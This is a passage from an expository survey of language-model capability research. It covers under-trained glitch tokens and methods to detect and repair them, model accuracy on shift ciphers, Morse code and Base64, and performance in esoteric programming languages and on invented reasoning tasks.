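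The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins measured only partly fit this. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.06 from the mean embedding, while the average token lies 1.00 away. In GPT-2 XL, the anomalous tokens are among the farthest from the mean, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. But in GPT-2 small, which also has tied weights, many of the anomalous tokens lie near the mean.

### Counting under-trained tokens

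Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a method of detection. For models with untied weights, they rank the tokens by the length of their input embeddings, because weight decay leaves unused ones short. For models with tied weights, they begin with a few tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders, and average their output vectors to get a reference, r. They then calculate for each token

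1 − (u · r) / (|u| |r|)

which is 0 when u points in the same direction as r. Since training pushes all unused tokens the same way, a low value suggests that a token was rarely or never the right answer.

The researchers took the 2% of each vocabulary ranked most likely to be undertrained and tested those tokens with repetitive prompts, which normally give the repeated token a high probability. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% after every prompt. To check the ranking, they used OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The measures tracked how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. When they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary instead of the top 2%, they confirmed only about a tenth more tokens.

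| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed, out of those tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,450 of 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma's | 3,161 of 5,117 |
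| Gemma 7B | Gemma's | 800 of 5,117 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it. GPT-NeoX has 10 confirmed tokens and OLMo has 178, which is good evidence for the explanation. The explanation also fits the fact that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 itself. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so the test measures how a model behaves and not just how often a token occurred.

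Tokens confirmed to be under-trained typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Many are left over from the merging process. Once the tokenizer has a merge for " TheNitromeFan", the shorter token " TheNitrome" hardly ever appears by itself. Others are placeholders, bytes that standard text encoding never uses, snippets of code and rare foreign words. A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to one Java file that tests how long a variable name can be.

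Without access to a model's weights, researchers must rely on its outputs. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they had identified in open models with the same tokenizer. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) looked for tokens after which a model's predictions had unusually low confidence, and reported 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in GPT-4's vocabulary.

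### Anomalous tokens in newer models

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a roughly day-long search through the vocabulary of two Chinese models. The author skipped most of the Chinese tokens and asked V3 to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. When given a word fragment, V3 usually completed it, returning "MERCHANTABILITY" for "CHANTABILITY". About a hundred of the anomalous tokens were words from Cebuano, which is spoken in the Philippines, or from other languages.

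Some tokens seemed to give the model almost no information, so it relied on the context. When " Nameeee" followed "John" as a surname, the model answered about John McCain or John the Baptist. This resembles the default described earlier, an average over what the missing part of the prompt might have been. R1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning and stopped reasoning. For other tokens, the model had learned part of the meaning. It associated the Cebuano word "kasarangang", which means "moderate", with temperature, perhaps because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climates.

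Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found a similar case in GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", the model wrote a word for "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. It had apparently learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. GPT-5 shares its tokenizer with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so Finke examined that model's embeddings. One group of tokens had very short embeddings, as Land and Bartolo's account predicts for unused tokens. But some of the longest embeddings were for Abkhaz words and for phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, and GPT-5 could translate several of them. One reader warned that many things besides frequency affect an embedding's length.

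Looking for unusual embeddings can miss some tokens that cause strange behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a detector on the observation that glitch tokens tend to cluster together in embedding space. *GlitchMiner* (2026) argues that such methods miss glitch tokens that don't fit the expected pattern. It instead searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models.

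How common the problem looks also depends on the definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In ten open models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary met this definition. In Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens did, about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Most of them are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. A model receives a token as one unit rather than as letters, so it can fail to spell even a fairly common token or count its characters.

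Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 among the current models with glitch tokens. But their source, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a prompt made of ordinary text, "see the below" followed by a dash, which the model appears to continue as a base model would.

### Repairs

Developers could avoid most under-trained tokens by building the tokenizer on the model's own training data. Researchers have also tried several repairs for models that are already trained. GlitchProber, from 2024, shifts neuron activity towards the values that normal tokens produce. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), from the same group as *GlitchPatch*, introduces GlitchEdit, which changes the token's embedding. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small trained branches to the later layers. These branches are active only when the prompt contains a listed token.

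*GlitchPatch* changes the prompt's tokens and leaves the model unchanged. For each glitch token, the researchers look for other tokens that spell the same string and test up to eight such sequences in full prompts. If the best one passes further checks, the program substitutes it whenever the glitch token appears. In one example, a model described the single token "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. When the string was split into familiar tokens, the model correctly described it as a library of icons.

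Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on their ten models:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GlitchProber | Neuron activity | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches in later layers | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the prompt | 85.1% |

Fan and colleagues had reported 86.9% for GlitchCleaner and 50.1% for GlitchProber, so the rates depend heavily on the models and tests. The repairs also work less well outside the three tests. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions, copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the input.

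Even so, GlitchPatch's success helps locate the fault. Its replacement tokenization works better than the canonical one despite being non-canonical. The rest of the network can evidently handle the string when it is split into tokens with well-trained embeddings.

### An unset row

If a token never occurs in the training distribution, its input embedding row has no effect on the loss of a model with untied weights. The model's response to the token is therefore non-identifiable, like its continuation of "abaa". The continuation of "abaa" is more constrained, however, because it shares all its parameters with predictions for ordinary strings, while none of those predictions use the unused token's input row.

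The particular answer may then come largely from the random starting numbers. If so, a second training run on the same text could turn " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a word other than "distribute". The comparison of OpenAI's base models fits this, since models with different bases preferred different substitutes, but those models also differed in size, which could explain the difference instead.

An inductive bias, by contrast, should recur across training runs, so the behaviour of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is poor evidence about new combinations of well-trained tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins's 100 nonsense strings were almost certainly new to GPT-J but made of common pieces, and it repeated all of them. It repeated only 17 of the 85 anomalous tokens.

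## Why can models read Base64 and some ciphers but not others?

GPT-J could repeat a random string of letters because every piece of it was familiar. Encoded text also consists of familiar pieces, but copying them is not enough to answer a message in a cipher. The model has to recover the original message.

Here is the word "cat" in six encodings:

| Encoding | "cat" | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rot-13 | png | Move each letter 13 places along the alphabet |
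| Caesar cipher | fdw | Move each letter 3 places |
| Atbash | xzg | Reverse the alphabet, so a becomes z |
| Morse code | -.-. .- - | Use dots and dashes for each letter |
| Bacon cipher | AAABA AAAAA BAABB | Use five A's and B's for each letter |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | Turn every three bytes into four characters |

Rot-13 and the Caesar cipher are both shift ciphers, of which there are 25, one for each distance a letter can move. Base64 is not meant to hide anything. Programs use it to send files through channels that accept only plain text, such as email. A computer stores "cat" as three bytes of eight bits each:

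01100011 01100001 01110100

Base64 cuts the same 24 bits into four groups of six:

011000 110110 000101 110100

In decimal, these binary numbers are 24, 54, 5 and 52. Base64 numbers its 64 characters (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /) from 0, so these four stand for Y, 2, F and 0.

Because the groups of six bits don't line up with the letters, a word looks different depending on where it starts. " cat", with a space in front, becomes "IGNhdA==", and "a cat" becomes "YSBjYXQ=", where the equals signs are padding. Only "Nhd" in the first and "jYX" in the second depend on the word "cat" alone. With three characters in front, as in "my cat", the result is "bXkgY2F0", which ends in "Y2F0", the encoding of "cat" on its own. Every word therefore has three Base64 forms, and the characters at its edges can also depend on the neighbouring letters.

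The tokenizer makes encoded text harder to read. In Base64, a single token can cover part of one four-character group and part of the next. Shift ciphers replace each letter with one other letter, but this turns the common strings that tokens are made from into uncommon ones. The model receives "the" as one token, but its rot-13 encoding, "gur", may be split into several.

### A procedure or a memory

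A model that decodes a rot-13 message correctly may have learned a general procedure of finding each letter's place in the alphabet, counting back by the shift, and writing the letter at that place. Or it may have memorized many encoded strings from web forums, such as "gur" for "the", and be filling the gaps with likely text. Either could produce correct answers on ordinary rot-13 messages.

Unusual ciphers and messages can help show whether a model is applying the decoding procedure or relying on memory and likely guesses. The procedure works as well for a shift of 12 letters as for a shift of 13, while memory is useless for a shift that people hardly ever use. The procedure also works for any message, but a model that fills gaps with likely text will go wrong when the true text is unlikely.

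A hypothesis between these two is that a model stores 26 letter pairs for each common cipher. These would let it decode a word it had never seen in rot-13 but would not help with a rare shift.

The training loss gives a model little reason to prefer the general procedure, because errors on a rare shift add almost nothing to it.

### Decoding in one step

McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran the first careful test of these predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked two post-trained models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site at each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave one example, and the model had to give the decoded sentence without writing out intermediate steps.

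OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers estimated how common each shift is from C4, a public collection of web text. Rot-13 was by far the most common, because people use it online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Shifts of 1 and 3, which appear in explanations of ciphers, came next. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got about half right with rot-13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with rot-13 and none with any other shift.

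No simple procedure can handle shifts of 1 and 3 and fail at 2. Both models could also spell more than 99% of a set of 1,000 single-token words, so ignorance of spelling doesn't explain the failures either.

Frequency alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with the more common rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Short shifts may also be easier for a model that has learned something about the cipher, and some evidence for this comes from models that write out their working.

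#### Unlikely messages

The researchers then kept to rot-13 and varied the message. The original sentences were ones a person might write, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones, and for a third, they also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

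In another test, the researchers replaced one word of each sentence with a similar but less likely one. GPT-4 decoded names that "were chanted for security reasons" as names that "were changed", and "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Both models gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

In a later paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

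P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the encoded text. In a cipher with a known shift, it should be 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, so the second factor, how likely the message is in general, should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives other messages some chance of fitting. If "owl" fits the encoded letters ten times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely after "a bridge of their", the model will favour "own" by 100 to 1.

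The less a model knows about a cipher, the more its answer depends on the second factor. GPT-4's wrong answers for rot-13 differed from the right ones by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. For a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous lines unrelated to the message. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor who founded a university as the beginning of "To be or not to be". The model could use almost nothing except the fact that the answer should be an English sentence, so it gave the same kind of default as a dictionary definition for a missing word.

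A model can also pick up the wrong information. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision and the political climate, written with a shift of 2, it took words about ciphers from the instructions and produced "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time."

#### The same cipher in both directions

Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation, and a model that follows this procedure should be equally good at both. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the probability of the output, which is high for decoded sentences and very low for encoded ones.

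When GPT-4 encoded less likely sentences, its accuracy fell further, to about 11%. The researchers conjecture that it had memorized the rot-13 versions of particular words, and so did worse with words that people rarely encode that way. This drop was much smaller than the one for decoding, and in the other tasks they tried, the probability of the input usually had little effect.

Frequency matters even among versions of a single code, such as Pig Latin. "Frog" becomes "ogfray", but people disagree about words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". A search of one large corpus found 68 examples of the first version, 46 of the second, 26 of the third and 8 of the fourth. GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin rose with the frequency of the version, from 23% to 42%, although the prompt always explained which one to use. The version made no significant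 difference to GPT-4's accuracy at decoding, where the model only has to remove the unfamiliar ending.

All these results come from post-trained models. The researchers attribute them to next-word prediction because it makes up most of the training, but they didn't test this by comparing base and post-trained versions. The later paper added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. The other two scored close to zero at nearly every shift.

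### Writing out the letters

If a model answers at once, it has to decode several letters for every token it writes. It can instead write out one letter at a time and then put the word together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 this way on seven-letter words, each exactly two tokens long. The words ranged from common ones, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

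GPT-4 got nothing right with most shifts when it answered without written steps, and writing them out raised its average accuracy to 32%. The researchers also gave it an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, and its answers were almost perfect. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, and its errors on the cipher had to do with the letters.

Its accuracy followed three patterns at once:

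- It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. Decoding a shift of 25 means going back 25 letters or forward just 1, so the middle shifts need the most counting. This is what one would expect of a real procedure that sometimes makes mistakes.
- It jumped at 13, which needs the most counting of all but is the most common shift.
- It was much higher for common words than for nonsense. With rot-13, the figures were 70% and 26%.

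The first pattern is evidence against pure memorization, since few people publish messages with a shift of 25. Some of the mistakes also look like errors in following a procedure. When GPT-4 could decode a message by going back 20 letters or forward 6, it sometimes mixed up the two and went in the wrong direction.

#### When the answer ignores the working

GPT-4 sometimes wrote down wrong letters but gave the right word as its final answer, and sometimes did the reverse. The table shows how often each happened out of 100 words.

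| | Shift of 4 | Rot-13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong letters, right answer: common words | 34 | 55 |
| Wrong letters, right answer: nonsense | 1 | 19 |
| Right letters, wrong answer: common words | 7 | 1 |
| Right letters, wrong answer: nonsense | 14 | 9 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 corrected its mistakes almost only when the answer was a common word, so it was probably picking the most likely word close to the letters it had written. With rot-13, it also recovered 19 of the nonsense words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorized a second way to get the answer, directly from the encoded word, for rot-13 but not for a shift of 4.

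That route can't consist only of remembered words, because nobody would have posted "xcbrouw" in rot-13. The 19 repairs better fit the intermediate hypothesis that the model has stored letter pairs or short fragments for one very common cipher.

The steps help only if the model writes them out. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps. But mistakes in the worked example made little difference, so the example mainly showed the model what format to follow.

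#### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was trained to write long reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the message was. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

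On likely messages, o1 was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with rot-13, but on less likely ones it did better with rot-13. It also wrote far more reasoning for the shift of 12, even in a test where its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. So a rare cipher can remain harder for a model even when the model decodes it about as accurately as a common one.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared reasoning models with older ones on encoding and decoding a mixture of Morse code and Caesar ciphers. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the answer matches the correct text completely.

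| Model | Entirely correct | Average similarity | Average tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0.50 | 554 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0.96 | 10,103 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | 0.56 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 0.96 | 14,971 |

The reasoning models, GPT-5 and R1, came very close to the right text on average but got more than half of the answers slightly wrong. A single mistake makes an answer wrong, and the model can make one at every letter. OpenAI's o4-mini did better with more reasoning, getting 14% entirely right at its low reasoning setting and 38% at its high one, where it wrote seven times as much. Four smaller models with 7 or 32 billion parameters got none right, even though two of them had been trained on R1's reasoning.

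More recent models do better, but not uniformly. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tested 16 models without tools in August 2026. Each of its ten cipher problems gave a rule and one encoded word, and only exact answers counted. One problem asked the models to decode "HOZBVW", which is "SLAYED" in Atbash. Average accuracy across the models, which ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest, was between 50% and 60%. GPT-5.5 averaged 90% over the four text-only problem sets, one of which was the ciphers, so it must have solved at least 60% of the ciphers even if it made no mistakes elsewhere.

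### Why Morse code is easy and Bacon's cipher is not

Shift ciphers differ only in the size of the shift. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) compares different kinds of code by encoding the same 501 harmless texts, including news headlines, medical advice and lines from Shakespeare, with each of nine methods. The models had to identify the method and recover the text. In the version shown here, the prompt contained one solved example of each method. The last column gives the length of the encoded text relative to the original, in tokens, using GPT-4's tokenizer.

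| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 99% | 90% | 90% | 2.48× |
| Atbash | 90% | 17% | 88% | 2.44× |
| Morse | 95% | 86% | 88% | 6.90× |
| Bacon | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7.93× |
| Rail fence | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.28× |
| Vigenère | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2.41× |
| Playfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27× |

The rail fence cipher rearranges the letters of a text without changing them, by writing them in a zigzag over several rows and then reading off each row. Vigenère changes the shift from letter to letter according to a secret word, and Playfair replaces letters in pairs. The other two methods, RSA and AES, are modern encryption, and scores on them were close to zero. This is expected for AES, because nobody can read it without the key.

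Morse code takes almost seven times as many tokens as the original text, yet all three models in the table read it well. The rail fence cipher takes only 2.28 times as many, but all three failed to read it, so length is not the main problem. Maskey and colleagues explain the difference by how often each method appears in training text. Web pages contain a lot of Morse code and many Caesar ciphers with a shift of 3, but few examples of Bacon's cipher. The researchers think a model can handle many extra tokens only if it learned the code in pretraining.

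This fits the results for shift ciphers, but the evidence is weaker. Unlike the study of shift ciphers, this one did not count how often the methods occur in any corpus. It also limited each answer to 1,536 tokens. An average text in Bacon's cipher took 760, so a model that tried to copy it out in groups of five could have reached the limit. Vigenère and Playfair are also harder to decode without the secret word, however common they are.

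The models differ most clearly on Atbash, which, like rot-13, uses a fixed table of 26 pairs of letters. GPT-4o rarely decoded it exactly, although its answers were often partly right. The reasoning model o4-mini got 88% right, so writing out the steps can make up for a lack of practice with a particular cipher. But o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o on Bacon's cipher, which also uses a fixed table.

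These answers were also biased toward likely text. GPT-4o mini decoded "Patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations" and then got almost all the rest of the sentence right. GPT-4o's exact-match scores were 16 percentage points lower on Shakespeare than on normal text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 9 points lower.

### What this suggests about Base64

Neither the studies of shift ciphers nor the comparison of nine methods included Base64, so any explanation has to rely on analogy. Base64 resembles Morse code and rot-13 in the ways that seem to matter. It has one standard version, uses no key, and is common online in emails, web pages and source code.

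A model could read ordinary English in Base64 by memorizing how common groups of three characters are encoded, without carrying out the full procedure with bits. It might know, for example, that "IHRo" is a space followed by "th". Lower-case letters and spaces can form 19,683 such groups, and a small fraction of them covers most text. However, a lot of the Base64 online encodes images and other files rather than sentences, so only some of it would help a model learn these groups.

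If models read Base64 by remembering groups of characters, they should read common words better than random passwords, and they should replace odd words with likely ones. A stricter test would move every character one place along Base64's own alphabet, turning "Y2F0" into "Z3G1". Someone who follows the decoding procedure would need only one extra step to undo this, while a model that relies on remembered groups would find every group new.

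### What a model represents about scrambled letters

To decode a word, a model needs information about which letters the word contains. Hou and colleagues looked for this information inside Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. They gave it normal words, misspelled words, random letters and special symbols, and trained a linear classifier on its activations at the last token to predict how many times each character occurred.

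Information about the characters rose sharply within the first two or three layers. In the later layers, it remained most accurate for normal words and symbols, less accurate for misspelled words, and least accurate for random letters. Text in a shift cipher looks much like random letters, so a model may start with less accurate information about its characters before decoding begins. This could help explain why GPT-4 could spell ordinary words almost perfectly but fail to decode them from a cipher.

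The classifier counted letters but ignored their order, which a decoder also needs. Like the linear formulas for chessboards, it shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It also doesn't show whether the network decodes the text or, if so, where. Qwen-2.5-7B got none of the cipher problems entirely right.

### Ciphers as unfamiliar languages

A known language in an unfamiliar script is also a kind of cipher, since each unfamiliar letter stands for something the model has seen in another form. *Rashid* (2026) uses this similarity to study how models learn a language from the prompt. It replaces each letter in real languages with another according to a secret table. The resulting language keeps its original grammar, but no model can have trained on text in it.

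A substitution cipher tests learning only if the model cannot decode the text and then use what it already knows. A 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution tables, so memorizing particular ones is not a practical way to decode the text. The usual method is to compare letter frequencies, which takes a lot of text.

*Rashid* therefore checks what happens when the instructions explicitly tell a model to decipher the text. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed that it was English. Often, instead of trying to decipher the text, it translated the word meanings in the prompt into the language it had guessed. *Rashid* concludes that whatever the model achieved in these languages came from learning them in the prompt.

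English is the most common language in most training data, so with this guess the model seems to be falling back on what is likely again. The conclusion is reasonable for that model, but a model that fails to name a language might still benefit from knowing similar grammar. This kind of learning also differs from reading rot-13, because the prompt has to supply the meanings of the words, which the model already learned from its training data in the case of rot-13.

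### Running a program

A model that can run code doesn't have to decode the text itself. For a shift cipher, it can write a short program that moves each letter back by the shift. The program for a shift of 12 differs from the one for rot-13 by a single number, and it works equally well on likely and unlikely messages. Python, a common programming language, can decode Base64 with one ready-made command.

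"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2024) mentions that a version of GPT-4 with code execution could do much better on the paper's tasks, but only as an informal observation, without figures. The improvement makes sense because the model can write a program of a kind that is common in its training data, instead of having to produce the decoded message itself, which may be very unlikely text.

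The model still has to copy the encoded message, which is unlikely text, into the program exactly, token by token. In rot-13, one miscopied letter spoils only one letter of the decoded message, but in Base64 a missing character shifts all the groups after it and turns the rest into nonsense.

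## How much do models lose on rare programming languages and altered reasoning tasks?

A model can write a cipher-decoding program in Python because the web is full of Python. The same program in a rarely used language would follow the same logic, but the model would have seen very little text like it. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on familiar material by keeping a task's difficulty fixed, making its form less familiar, and seeing how far the score falls.

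Comparing a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task only works if the two versions are equally difficult and the researchers know which one is familiar. Companies keep the training data of the strongest models secret, so nobody outside can count how often a language or a type of puzzle occurs in it. Researchers can test these models using estimates of rarity from public sources, but they can't be sure the estimates match the training data. They can also train small models on data they generate themselves, though it's unclear whether the results apply to large models.

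### Five languages that few people use

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested five large post-trained models on esoteric programming languages, which people invent as challenges or curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

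All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. To estimate how rare each language is, they counted the public projects labeled with it on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Python had 684,596.

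The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the highest score in the study. The model always received a description of the language. In the last column, it could also revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results, including the expected outputs.

| Language | Public projects | Description only | With three solved examples | With test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
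| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any of the 60 problems above the easiest level, whatever the method. The Python test is essential to the argument because it uses the same problems. An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* compared the esoteric scores with the 85–95% that models reach on standard benchmarks, which contain different problems.

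Solved examples hardly helped. Across all models and languages, they raised the number of correct programs from 26 to 31 out of 2,000. That is a gain of 0.25 percentage points, although Sharma and Chopra report 0.8. Giving the models eight attempts at each problem did not help much either.

### Rare or just difficult?

These languages are rare, and their designers also made them hard to use on purpose. In Brainfuck, even adding 5 and 7 is awkward. A program reads the digits as the character codes 53 and 55, so if it just adds them and prints the result, it prints the letter "l", which has code 108. To print "12", the program has to convert the digits to numbers, add them, split the sum into two digits and convert those back to character codes. A programmer with equal practice in both languages would still make more mistakes in Brainfuck than in Python.

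The objection is that solutions are hard to express in eight commands. Sharma and Chopra reply that models can now solve olympiad mathematics problems, so difficulty alone cannot explain scores near zero. But success in mathematics doesn't show that models can cope with so few commands, and the Python scores had already shown that the problems themselves are easy. The study has no human scores for comparison. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that establishing the cause would take an invented language of matched complexity, with researchers controlling how much of it a model sees in training.

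The project counts for Befunge-98 and Whitespace also fit the rarity explanation poorly. Befunge-98 has fewer labelled projects, yet the models did best in it and never solved a problem in Whitespace. The paper contradicts its own figures by grouping Whitespace with the rarer languages and Befunge-98 with the more common ones.

The zero for Whitespace may mostly measure whether a model can write a long answer in invisible characters, and may have little to do with programming. Sharma and Chopra report that the models kept adding visible text even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to the paper's appendix, the three solved examples for each language were problems from the benchmark, although according to the main text the examples gave away no answers. If the appendix is right, the models had three of the 80 Whitespace solutions in their prompts and still got none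 right.

Examples can help more when a language resembles one that is common in the model's training data. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, which is derived from Python. In Sharma and Chopra's account of that study, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

### The same problems with tools

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same 80 problems to models working as agents (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). An agent could save files, run its programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers per problem, but it did not see the hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

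This time, GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck and 100% in each of the other three languages. The model and the problems were the same as in the first study, so its training data can't have made its low scores there inevitable.

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program instead of writing Brainfuck directly, which the researchers call metaprogramming. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly in Brainfuck to add two numbers, but the program failed. The model then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python, the model could name each memory cell and reuse code for steps such as printing a number.

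The researchers then told the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. They gave three weaker agents a written description of the generator strategy, either alone or with Python code for common steps. The code contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Normal conditions | Direct Brainfuck only | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
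| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 29 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 27 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | – | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | – | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | – | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck directly and 79 with a Python generator. The first number is a better measure of how well it writes Brainfuck, because Python let it replace most of an unfamiliar task with a familiar one, as running code does for ciphers. Even 29 is far more than the 5 it solved in the first study, probably because it could now test its programs on inputs it chose.

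Agents with similar scores on familiar tasks can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, but they averaged 99.7% and 11.3% across the four esoteric languages. These are complete agents, and they differ in more than their base models. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were strictly new to any of the agents, because the training data are secret.

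### Written reasoning on an invented task

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* and trained their own models from scratch. They tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out the steps) helps a model solve kinds of problems that aren't in its training data.

Their main task applies two operations to short strings of letters. "Rotate" is rot-13, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem names two operations to apply in order, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. The researchers measured how accuracy changed as the test problems became less like the training problems:

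| Test problems | Steps and answer all correct | Similarity to the correct text (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 1.00 |
| New combination of two familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| One familiar operation and one new one | 0% | 0.45 |
| New operations only | 0% | 0.29 |

Similarity fell gradually, but exact accuracy collapsed at the first change. In one test, the models trained on rotate–shift, shift–rotate and shift–shift and were then tested on rotate–rotate. They always got the first step right and almost never the second. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar pattern from training, rotate–shift.

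In that training data, the second instruction was always "shift" when the first was "rotate", so a model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and score as well as one that followed both. The training data had only three combinations of instructions, and the failure resembles what Behnia and colleagues found when facts appeared in too few templates. It may be due more to the lack of variety than to chain-of-thought reasoning.

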